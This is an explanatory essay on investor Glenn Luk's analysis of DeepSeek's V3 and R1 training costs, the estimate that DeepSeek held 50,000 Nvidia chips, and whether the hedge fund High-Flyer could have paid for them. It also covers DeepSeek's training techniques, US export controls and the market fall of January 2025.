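# Glenn Luk on DeepSeek V3, R1 and the market reaction of January 2025

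## Glenn Luk, DeepSeek and the market fall of January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence laboratory, released its models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. They came close to the best American systems of the time, and the company put the computing cost of training V3 at under $6 million. US technology shares fell steeply on 27 January 2025 as investors reacted. Glenn Luk, an investor who writes about China's economy on the social network X, was one of many people who tried to explain the episode. Much of the debate was about whether DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, whether the hedge fund behind it could have paid for them, and whether the shock came from the West underestimating China.

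Luk came to the subject from finance. In *Glenn Luk*, an April 2024 interview on the Manifold podcast, he told the host, physicist Steve Hsu, that he grew up in suburban New Jersey with family ties to Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and that he was programming an Apple II at nine or ten. He studied finance and computer science in Philadelphia. After the dot-com crash he joined Deutsche Bank in Hong Kong, where he worked for three years on mergers and acquisitions, largely for state-owned oil, gas and power companies. In 2004 he moved to New York to join the technology group of Investcorp, a Bahrain-based private equity firm, which buys large stakes in companies and tries to raise their value. He started with semiconductors and telecom equipment and stayed for close to a decade. In 2014 he and some friends started a business around the healthcare.com domain to help Americans understand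 and buy health insurance, and he has been investing in technology companies since. His background makes him better equipped to judge what a company could afford than how its engineers trained a neural network.

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as a side project to High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, which trades on mathematical models. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay for Stanford University, Charles Mok writes that High-Flyer already used AI for its trading decisions and that Liang had been collecting Nvidia chips since 2021. Liang thought Chinese technology companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people. He hired mostly new graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities and let them choose much of their own work. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, though how much it could afford to spend is disputed.

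AI models are trained and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which Nvidia makes. According to NSDPI (2025), a national security institute at the University of Virginia, High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s for a computing cluster before the United States restricted their sale. In October 2022, new US export controls cut off Chinese access to both the A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers that exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly but did AI arithmetic just as fast. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the think tank RAND, rates the H800 as a match for the H100 and faults the Commerce Department for taking a year to correct its rules after noticing the mistake within a month. High-Flyer bought H800s in that interval, but NSDPI could not establish how many. After October 2023, Chinese buyers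 were limited to the H20, whose computing performance RAND puts at 6.7 times worse than the H100's. The H100, H800 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but the A100 does not, which matters for any count of DeepSeek's chips.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

V3 is a large language model, a network of numerical parameters that DeepSeek adjusted over 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text until the network predicted the next token well. The cost of this training depends mainly on how many parameters work on each token, how many tokens there are, and how much useful arithmetic the engineers get out of each GPU. DeepSeek saved money by using fewer parameters on each token and getting more useful arithmetic out of each GPU, not by training on fewer tokens.

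V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token. It can do this because it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which the main processing block in most layers consists of many small sub-networks, called experts. A router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The block then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the output of a shared expert that handles every token. The network can therefore store a great deal while using roughly as much computation per token as a model with 37 billion parameters.

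The weak point of such designs is the router. If it keeps choosing the same few experts, the GPUs that hold them become a bottleneck while the rest sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a penalty strong enough to work also makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler correction. The router adds a number, called a bias, to each expert's score when it picks experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After every training step, the bias of an overloaded expert goes down by a small fixed amount, and that of an underused one goes up. DeepSeek kept only a tiny penalty in the training objective, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

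A second technique, multi-head latent attention, saves money mostly after training, when people use the model. Each new token that a language model generates depends on all the earlier ones, so the GPU stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and the values, to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation this cache takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector, which the GPU stores with a small extra key that encodes the token's position. *How DeepSeek Did It*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the size of the cache as 70 kilobytes per token, against 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Over 128,000 tokens, the length to which DeepSeek extended V3, that comes to about 9 gigabytes, against 66 for Llama. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller cache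 helps explain how DeepSeek could charge its users so little.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed of the matrix multiplications that make up most of training, and it saves memory. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. Engineers normally scale a whole table of numbers by its largest entry to fit that range, so a single outlier can push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an outlier would affect only its own group. It used groups of 128 numbers for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

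When the H800 sums a long series of 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers reduced this error by moving the partial sums into 32-bit registers after every 128 terms. They kept the most sensitive components, including attention and the router, in higher precision throughout. Before using these methods for V3, they tested them on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and compared the results with 16-bit training. The gap in prediction error stayed below 0.25%, which is within the random variation between runs.

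The remaining problem was the constant movement of tokens between GPUs, because DeepSeek had spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Data moved at 160 gigabytes per second within a server, over the connection that Nvidia had slowed for the Chinese market, and at 50 between servers. DeepSeek estimated that communication would take about as long as computation, so GPUs that did one and then the other would compute only about half the time.

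DeepSeek addressed this with DualPipe, a scheduling method that lets each GPU compute and communicate at the same time. It pairs one batch of text moving forward through the network, when the model makes its predictions, with another moving backward, when the software calculates corrections to the parameters. While the GPU computes on one batch, it sends and receives data for the other. The engineers also limited each token to at most four servers, and sent it over the slow connection only once per server before passing it to the right GPUs inside. DeepSeek reports that, with these methods, nearly all communication took place during computation. Since the two had taken equal time, this would nearly double the useful work done per hour.

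### The $5.6 million figure

This work is measured in GPU-hours, each equal to one GPU working for one hour. DeepSeek published its total, broken down by stage, and priced it at an assumed rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Dividing the total by the 2,048 H800s in the cluster gives the running time in hours.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 | Time on 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54 days |
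| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 57 days |

No one paid this amount, because DeepSeek ran the job on what it describes as its own cluster. The $2 rate is a convention for converting GPU-hours into dollars, and at $3 the same run would cost $8.4 million. Neither figure is the price of buying the 2,048 GPUs that DeepSeek needed for the whole two months.

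DeepSeek itself stated the main limit, which is that the total covers only the final training run, the computation that produced the released model. It leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component to see how much it contributed.) The total would exclude the trillion-token trials of 8-bit arithmetic, for instance, and salaries. The table also has no line for training the early R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning in post-training. The final run also went unusually well, and the engineers never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat work.

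Interconnects' newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned early against treating the cost of the final training run as a guide to what such models cost. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis made the same point in *deepseek debates*. They wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that if this had been the whole expense, Anthropic would have had no reason to raise billions from Google and Amazon. The money also goes on experiments, new architectures, data and staff. These objections don't make DeepSeek's figure false, but the fair comparison is with the cost of another model's final run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was tens of millions of dollars, far less than the billions that companies were spending on data centres.

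Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison, because Meta published its training hours. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours on about 15 trillion tokens, 11 times as many hours as V3 on nearly the same amount of text. At $2 an hour, that would cost $62 million. Outsiders could not audit DeepSeek's hours, but the comparison suggests they were plausible. Llama is a dense model, meaning it uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 10.9 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. V3 therefore needed roughly an eleventh of the arithmetic, which is in line with the hours DeepSeek reported.

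The match is a little too close to rely on heavily, since Meta used H100s and 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek should have gained some extra speed from its 8-bit arithmetic. It presumably lost part of that gain to the overhead of running so many small experts. Still, 2.788 million hours is about what one would expect for a model of this design, without any hidden computation. The comparison also suggests that most of the saving came from the mixture of experts, which cut the work by a factor of about eleven, and that the engineering on the H800 kept DeepSeek from losing that saving.

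DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests, and was particularly strong in mathematics and competitive programming. V3 trailed both models on factual questions in English. SemiAnalysis thought the comparison with GPT-4o made V3 look more impressive than it was, because OpenAI had released that model in May 2024 and the computation needed to reach a given level falls quickly. That seems right, and V3 therefore looks more like a very good result within an existing trend than a break from it.

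### R1 and the week to 27 January

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering and can check and revise its work as it goes. OpenAI's o1 was the best-known model of this kind. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, without human-written solutions to imitate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one or its code ran correctly, and when its reasoning followed the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement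 learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model produce many solutions, kept the best, and trained on those together with ordinary writing tasks, about 800,000 samples in all. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek had not disclosed what R1 cost, so many people used V3's $5.6 million instead. That week, the blogger TheZvi complained in *DeepSeek* that they were treating the computing cost of one model as the full cost of creating another. He did not blame DeepSeek for the mistake, which he thought Western commentators had mostly made on their own.

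DeepSeek had published the figure with V3 on 26 December, a month before investors reacted. Interconnects noted that much of the Western AI world was on its Christmas holiday at the time. R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. In the following week, the law professor Angela Zhang argued in the *Financial Times* that export controls had pushed Chinese laboratories to become more efficient, while Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted. By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Mok records the app as the top free app in the United States and 51 other countries.

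Jeremy Kahn's *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% that Monday, as investors suddenly became unsure how many of its GPUs the AI industry would need. Mok puts the loss in market value at $589 billion. The shares regained about 9% on Tuesday. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, but also a positive development because it might mean spending less for the same result.

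Luk posted his fullest known comment on DeepSeek and the market fall, a 32-post thread on X, that Friday, 31 January. No earlier post by him on V3's techniques or training cost can be recovered.

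## The estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips

In his thread, Luk worked through a table SemiAnalysis had published that day, which estimated how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek could use and what they had cost. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources and counted 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. Without the A100s, the total is 50,000 Hopper chips, the number most people repeated. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) cited another number from the SemiAnalysis article, $1.3 billion of capital expenditure on servers.

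SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" around 50,000 Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. The chips were in several locations, and the two companies used them for trading, research, training models and serving users. SemiAnalysis added that they had "orders for many more H20's", which leaves it unclear whether all 30,000 H20s in the total had arrived. If most were still on order, the two companies might have had little more than 20,000 Hopper chips.

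A small piece of evidence supports the stricter reading. When millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's app, the service kept failing and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing capacity is far more likely. Nvidia's H20 is well suited to serving users, so 30,000 of them should have helped a good deal.

### Luk's corrections to the table

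Luk had four objections, all about the bookkeeping. He pointed out that the table's total of 60,000 included the A100s. Anyone who matched the spending total to "50,000 Hopper GPUs" was therefore mixing up two different sets of chips.

He also noticed that the total column added up average prices instead of averaging them. Adding the price of one H20 to the price of one H100 gives the cost of buying one of each. To get the average price for a fleet with three times as many H20s as H100s, each price must be weighted by the number of chips. The mistake looks careless but probably mattered little, since the spending on each type depends only on its own price and count.

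More importantly, he found that the spending total left out one column, apparently the H100s. CSIS gives SemiAnalysis's later total as $1.63 billion, about $330 million more than the first, which supports his finding. Divided among 10,000 chips, the difference is $33,000 per chip, including its share of the server, a believable price for an H100. The difference would fit the 10,000 H800s almost as well, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show which column was missing.

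Luk's remaining complaint was that the table mislabelled the cost of ownership. Total cost of ownership is the purchase price plus the cost of running the equipment over a stated number of years. Deccan Herald confused this total with capital expenditure, which excludes operating costs, when it reported that much of the $1.3 billion in capital expenditure went on operating the chips.

After these corrections, Luk calculated one pair of figures for the whole fleet and another for the Hopper chips alone. The last row below comes from the current version of the SemiAnalysis article, which gives about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for running them, a total of $2.54 billion, or $636 million a year over four years.

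| Estimate | Chips | Server spending | Cost of ownership per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, first version | 60,000, apparently without the cost of the H100s | $1.3 billion | not comparable |
| Luk, whole fleet | 60,000 | $1.6 billion | $640 million |
| Luk, Hopper chips only | 50,000 | $1.4 billion | $545 million |
| SemiAnalysis, current version | 60,000 | $1.6 billion | $636 million |

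Luk's arithmetic is correct. Using the more exact $1.63 billion changes the last figure to $644 million, which differs from his $640 million only because of rounding. His two pairs of figures also imply that the A100s cost about $200 million to buy. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report that High-Flyer had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres by mid-2022, when it owned more than 10,000 A100s. The two amounts don't measure quite the same thing, but they are close enough to suggest that the prices in the table were realistic.

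SemiAnalysis changed its total within days. Deccan Herald was still reporting $1.3 billion at 8:30 a.m. Indian time on 1 February (10 p.m. on 31 January in New York). *DeepSeek Could Have 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Law, 2025) gave the higher figure on 4 February. SemiAnalysis may have made the change on the first day, because TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek's real cost and the new AI reasoning paradigm, explained* (2025), a summary of a talk show dated 31 January, already includes the $944 million. This is weak evidence, since the summary could have been written later.

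The free part of the SemiAnalysis article has no correction note. Luk published the right total on the day the wrong one appeared and may have prompted the change, but other readers, or SemiAnalysis itself, could easily have noticed the missing column.

### Where the 50,000 came from

None of this affects the estimated number of chips. SemiAnalysis multiplied its counts by prices to get the costs, so correcting the multiplication cannot show whether the counts were right.

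Luk thought the table of 31 January was the key source of the 50,000 figure, but Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, had already been using that total for two months when the table broke it down. In November 2024, a month before V3 came out, Patel posted on X that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips and that people should stop acting as if it had only its 10,000 A100s. *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, a profile by the newsletter ChinaTalk, called the number Patel's "best guess".

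The claim had grown by the time Alexandr Wang told CNBC that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s", which he said it could not discuss because of the export controls. Sherwood News quotes him in *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs*. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on X. *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*, from the German technology site heise, suggests that Wang may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. SemiAnalysis also distinguished between the two in its article.

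Counting all 50,000 chips as H100s roughly doubles the estimate of DeepSeek's computing power. By RAND's comparison of the chips, the 30,000 H20s in the table are equivalent to about 4,500 H100s, and the whole Hopper fleet is equivalent to about 24,500. In Wang's version, all the chips are also contraband, compared with one in five in SemiAnalysis's version.

Some people in China thought even the smaller claim was much too high. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* records the view that DeepSeek definitely had fewer than 50,000 GPUs, with about 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s bought before the ban. But this estimate is based on public information and the assumption that DeepSeek took compliance too seriously to buy banned chips. Public information is a poor guide to chips that a company would have reason to hide. Patel's anonymous sources might know about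 such chips, but nobody outside SemiAnalysis can check what they told him.

### V3's chips and the rest of the fleet

The estimate of 50,000 chips is relevant to how much DeepSeek had invested as a company, but not to how many GPU-hours V3's final training run took. Many readers nonetheless treated it as disproving DeepSeek's report that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* treated the large fleet as undermining the idea that DeepSeek had trained its models with far less investment than its rivals.

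Patel himself distinguished between the chips DeepSeek owned and those it used to train V3. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, recorded shortly after the market fall, he said that DeepSeek had publicly given only two numbers, the 10,000 GPUs bought in 2021 and the roughly 2,000 used for V3. His firm believed the total was "closer to 50,000", including GPUs used by the hedge fund and for research. He compared this with Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s after buying more than 400,000 GPUs. Meta used about 4% of its GPUs, and DeepSeek's 2,048 would also be about 4% of 50,000, so it is normal for a company to use a small part of its chips for its best-known model.

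Developing V3 didn't require a hidden stock of chips either. On the same podcast, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert said that laboratories usually spend two to four times as much computation on experiments as on the final run. For V3, this would bring the total to between 8.4 million and 13.9 million GPU-hours. The 2,048 H800s could supply almost 18 million in a year, and according to Patel, DeepSeek had bought them in late 2023, so there was time to do all of V3's experiments and the final run on them. DeepSeek probably had more chips, because it was working on other models too, but V3's existence isn't evidence that it had 50,000.

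There are good reasons to believe that the chips were H800s. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's techniques make most sense on chips with slow connections to each other. Engineers with H100s would have had much less reason to use them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* also found it implausible that DeepSeek had misrepresented its training cost. But as CSIS points out, a company can train one model on H800s and still have H100s elsewhere, and some Chinese news reports claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

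### Evidence since then

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, published in April 2025, found no technical evidence that the company had evaded export controls. The reviewers could not confirm the figure of 2,048 H800s, but calculated that DeepSeek's methods would produce the reported efficiency on that hardware. Testing this would mean buying H800s, rewriting DeepSeek's low-level code and measuring the speed, which they considered slow and expensive. They suggested that investigators look instead at power consumption, materials and staffing. This seems sensible, because a finished model provides very little evidence about the hardware used to train it, and none about chips that its developer used for something else.

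DeepSeek repeated in May 2025 that its training cluster had 2,048 H800s, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper Liang co-wrote. The paper adds that training V3 took about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, which makes a rough check possible. Multiplying by 14.8 trillion tokens and dividing by the pre-training time gives about 390 trillion operations per second for each GPU, around 40% of an H800's theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic and half that share in 8-bit. Good engineers could reach that speed. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore consistent with each other, though all of them come from DeepSeek.

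*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s, starting from V3, at a computing cost of about $294,000. It had also used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model. SemiAnalysis had argued in January that the original R1 paper left out the amount of computation because including it would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it admitted. The disclosed cost is only about a twentieth of V3's. If the figure is accurate, DeepSeek had not hidden anything remarkable by leaving it out, at least about this model.

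The 10,000 H100s are still the hardest part of the estimate to check, though getting them would have been possible. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s into China was under way by early 2024, and journalists at *The Information* interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales worth more than $100 million. At $33,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s would have cost $330 million, a large but possible share of that trade. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. Nvidia responded that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official's statement supports SemiAnalysis on the type of chip but doesn't include a number.

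A recording of Liang talking to investors, leaked in July 2026, may give DeepSeek's own count. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, dates the meeting to 20 May and reports a fleet of 20,000 GPUs. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Two other reports make it more likely that Liang spoke to investors along these lines, but neither confirms the number of GPUs. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes minutes of an investor meeting, seen by the Chinese business news service Yicai, in which Liang named resources as the biggest gap with the United States. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that the company suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread.

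By then DeepSeek was also using Chinese chips. According to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Liang put DeepSeek's allocation from Huawei at about 16,000 accelerators, which he considered equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series GPUs. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for running models, but estimates that matching one Nvidia chip in training a leading model would take eight to ten of Huawei's. He also sees no proof that DeepSeek did the main training of V4, its 2026 model, on Huawei hardware, and thinks it still keeps its Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

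A fleet of 20,000 would fit the stricter reading of SemiAnalysis's estimate (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and most of the H20s still on order) much better than a reading in which all 50,000 Hopper chips were already in hand. But Liang was speaking almost sixteen months after SemiAnalysis published its table, and the leaked total isn't broken down by chip type. He may have left out High-Flyer's machines, or counted newer chips that are each as powerful as several H800s.

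## Whether High-Flyer could have paid for the chips

After correcting the table, Luk asked who could have bought all these chips. He doubted that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's known backer, had ever earned anything close to $1.6 billion.

### High-Flyer's rise and losses

Liang and two university classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008 and set up High-Flyer in 2015. It grew quickly once it started using machine learning to pick stocks. According to a Bloomberg profile that TechCentral republished in January 2025, High-Flyer's flagship product beat its benchmark index by a total of 120 percentage points over three years. The money High-Flyer invests for its clients and owners passed 90 billion yuan (more than $12 billion) in 2021.

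High-Flyer spent a good part of its income on computers. Baptista reported for Reuters that a first cluster of 1,100 A100s cost 200 million yuan and began operating in 2020, and that a second, with around 10,000 A100s, cost 1 billion yuan and was finished a year later. Together they cost about $185 million at the exchange rates of the time, close to the $180 million in the *Financial Times* report. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper on the larger cluster, explains that the engineers roughly halved the cost of construction by using the version of the A100 that fits a standard server slot, which gave them 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 servers.

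In December 2021, after record losses at some of its funds, High-Flyer admitted that its AI had mistimed trades and told investors that it felt "deeply guilty". It stopped accepting new money and said it would shrink. Three months later, its marketing head advised clients who disliked volatility to withdraw their money. By January 2025, its assets were around 60 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg.

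Liang founded DeepSeek during this decline, and his stated reasons had little to do with making money. Yu (2023) interviewed him that May for *The Madness of High-Flyer*, published in the Chinese business publication Waves. Liang said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason if he had to. He said that DeepSeek had no direct connection with finance and that he wanted to test conjectures about intelligence, such as that human thought may be essentially a language process. A few GPUs would have been enough for investing alone. He compared the big cluster to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and because someone at home is eager to play.

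Venture capital funds, which wanted products and a way to sell their stakes, were not keen on this. Quantitative funds such as High-Flyer stepped in instead. Caixin Global's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) names Ubiquant as another that took on the expensive early training of language models.

### Luk's estimate of the fund's income

Luk starts from the fact that assets under management are not income. A fund company invests this money but can't spend it on servers. Many reports blurred the difference. ChinaTalk, for example, introduced High-Flyer as a hedge fund "last valued at $8 billion", but that was roughly the size of its funds, not the value of the company. Bloomberg's profile compared High-Flyer with similar firms and put Liang's assumed 51% stake at $71 million, so the whole company would be worth about $139 million. That seems too low for a business that had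 spent more than this on GPUs, but the gap between this estimate and $8 billion shows how much the distinction matters.

High-Flyer earns management fees, which are a yearly percentage of the assets it manages, and performance fees, which are a share of any gains. Luk assumed a management fee of 1% on $7 billion, or $70 million a year. Performance fees depend on gains, and he noted that High-Flyer's returns had been flat since 2021. He estimated that the company had had about $400 million to reinvest over its whole life.

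He also cited a June 2020 interview with High-Flyer's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, available in English as Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. Lu said the company put about 70% of its annual revenue into research and development. At that rate, $400 million of reinvestment would require lifetime revenue of about $570 million.

The table below compares the cost of several purchases with Luk's two income figures. The third row, which is not Luk's, values the 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate at $33,000 each. It excludes the H20s, which may still have been on order.

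| Purchase | Cost | Years of management fees at $70 million | Share of Luk's $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, at Luk's price | $70 million | 1 | 18% |
| High-Flyer's two A100 clusters | $185 million | 2.6 | 46% |
| 20,000 H100s and H800s | $660 million | 9.4 | 165% |
| All 50,000 Hopper chips | $1.4 billion | 20 | 350% |
| Whole fleet of 60,000 | $1.6 billion | 23 | 400% |

High-Flyer could therefore have paid for the cluster that trained V3 with one year's management fees, but paying for the whole fleet would have taken 23 years of fees. Luk concluded that a much larger fleet would have needed outside money that nobody had disclosed.

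If Luk was right about the income, High-Flyer could not have afforded even 20,000 Hopper chips. The $400 million is a lifetime total, so the cost of the A100 clusters has to come out of it, which leaves about $215 million. At his price, that would buy about 6,300 H800s, with nothing left for salaries.

### How good the premises are

High-Flyer doesn't publish its fees, so the 1% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. An outside analyst whom Bloomberg consulted a year later used the same rate. The $7 billion is less certain. In February 2025 a member of High-Flyer's marketing department told a Chinese newspaper that the company managed just over 20 billion yuan, or $2.8 billion, as Yicai Global (2025) reported. A 1% fee on that would be only $28 million a year, and Luk's estimate would be far too high.

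The lower number probably covers only part of the business. Zheng (2026), in *Nearly 200 Funds Owned by DeepSeek's Founder Sign Up*, counts 153 funds under one High-Flyer management company and 41 under another. In January 2026 High-Flyer was managing more than 70 billion yuan. Its funds had returned 56.6% on average over the previous year, and it had stopped taking outside money some years before. Without new deposits, it must have started 2025 with about 45 billion yuan, or $6 billion, so Luk's $7 billion looks about right for when he was writing.

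It is too low for 2021, when 1% of $12 billion would have brought in $120 million. The larger problem with his lifetime figure is the performance fees from the good years. If High-Flyer took 20% of gains, a common rate, and 50 billion yuan of assets rose by a fifth in one year, the fee would be 2 billion yuan, or about $310 million. That is more than three-quarters of what Luk allowed for the company's whole history.

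No one outside High-Flyer knows whether it had a year like that, but its spending suggests that it had something similar. In 2020 Lu said that it had invested nearly 200 million yuan in computing over the previous three years, more than half of it in hardware. Within about a year it finished a cluster costing five times as much. A full year of 1% management fees would not have covered that cost, even when High-Flyer's assets were at their peak. In 2023 Liang told Yu that High-Flyer gave hundreds of millions of yuan to charity every year and could redirect this money if DeepSeek needed it. A company living on 500 million yuan of management fees would find it difficult to give away that much.

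Luk's case is stronger for 2022 to 2024, the years that matter most. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in a March 2024 article, which Pekingnology quotes, that High-Flyer's funds had lost an average of 9.5% since the start of the year. They had returned 13% a year since 2016, so most of the gains must have come early. Funds usually charge a performance fee only once a client's investment has risen above its previous peak, so a bad year also reduces the fees from the recovery after it.

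Fortune (2025) cites data that seem to contradict this, showing that at least five High-Flyer funds beat their benchmarks by more than 20% on average over five years. But a fund can beat a falling index and still lose money. Whether High-Flyer earned anything from such a result would depend on whether its contracts pay it for absolute gains or for gains over the index.

### The owners' money, loans and leases

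Besides earning fees, fund managers usually keep money of their own in their funds, and the gains on it belong to them. Luk's estimate leaves this out, and High-Flyer has never disclosed the amount. If the owners held a tenth of 60 billion yuan, for instance, they would have had more than $800 million, twice Luk's lifetime figure. They would have had to sell investments to buy chips with this money, but Liang holds 99% of the voting rights in High-Flyer, according to Baptista, so few people could have stopped him.

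Borrowing would have helped less, because repaying $660 million over four years takes $165 million a year before interest, more than double Luk's figure for management fees. A bank could also hardly have accepted smuggled H100s as security. High-Flyer shared the machines with DeepSeek, but that only changes which company records the cost, since both depended on the same income.

The main obstacle was the purchase price. Running costs may have been lower than the SemiAnalysis table implies. The table puts them at about $236 million a year for the whole fleet, but Liang told Yu that electricity and maintenance cost about 1% of the hardware's price each year, which would be $16 million. He left out labour, and SemiAnalysis probably included other items that he didn't have in mind. Still, High-Flyer had been building its own server rooms since it outgrew a commercial data centre at a few hundred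 GPUs.

At the end of his thread, Luk suggested that DeepSeek might have rented even the 2,048 H800s it used for V3. At the rate of $2 per GPU-hour in DeepSeek's calculation, renting them would have cost about $36 million a year, half of Luk's estimate of the purchase price. But DeepSeek called the machines "our own cluster" in the V3 report, and Patel said that the company had bought the chips. The phrase could be stretched to cover machines on a long, exclusive lease, but that reading is unnecessary because, on Luk's own numbers, High-Flyer could afford to buy them.

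The remaining possibility is undisclosed outside money. Liang was looking for some in 2023, when he described High-Flyer to Yu as "one of our funders" and said that he was talking to others. By July 2024 he no longer seemed interested. He told Waves that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon, and that its problem "has never been money, but the embargo on high-end chips". If he meant it, DeepSeek had money but could not buy the chips it wanted, which would fit a modest fleet better than one of 50,000.

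DeepSeek's ownership also makes a secret investor less likely. Dataconomy (2025), drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives Liang's stake as 84%, with people tied to High-Flyer holding the rest. An outsider who had paid for a billion dollars' worth of chips would normally have wanted shares. A private loan or a government subsidy is still possible, since neither would appear in the list of shareholders, but there is no evidence of either. Baptista could not establish how much High-Flyer had put into DeepSeek.

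### The 2025 recovery

High-Flyer did much better in the year after Luk wrote. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) ranks its 56.6% return second among Chinese quantitative funds managing more than 10 billion yuan. The industry average was 30.5%. Li Minghong, an investment director at a Shanghai fund company, estimated that High-Flyer could have earned more than $700 million from this, assuming a 1% management fee and a 20% performance fee.

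His assumptions can be checked against the size of the funds. A rise from 45 billion to 70 billion yuan is a gain of 25 billion, on which a 20% performance fee would be 5 billion. The management fee adds at most 0.7 billion, for a total of about 5.7 billion yuan ($800 million), nearly nine-tenths of it from performance fees. Huxiu's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) reports a rumoured annual profit of about 5 billion yuan, which is suspiciously close to Li's revenue estimate and may well come from it.

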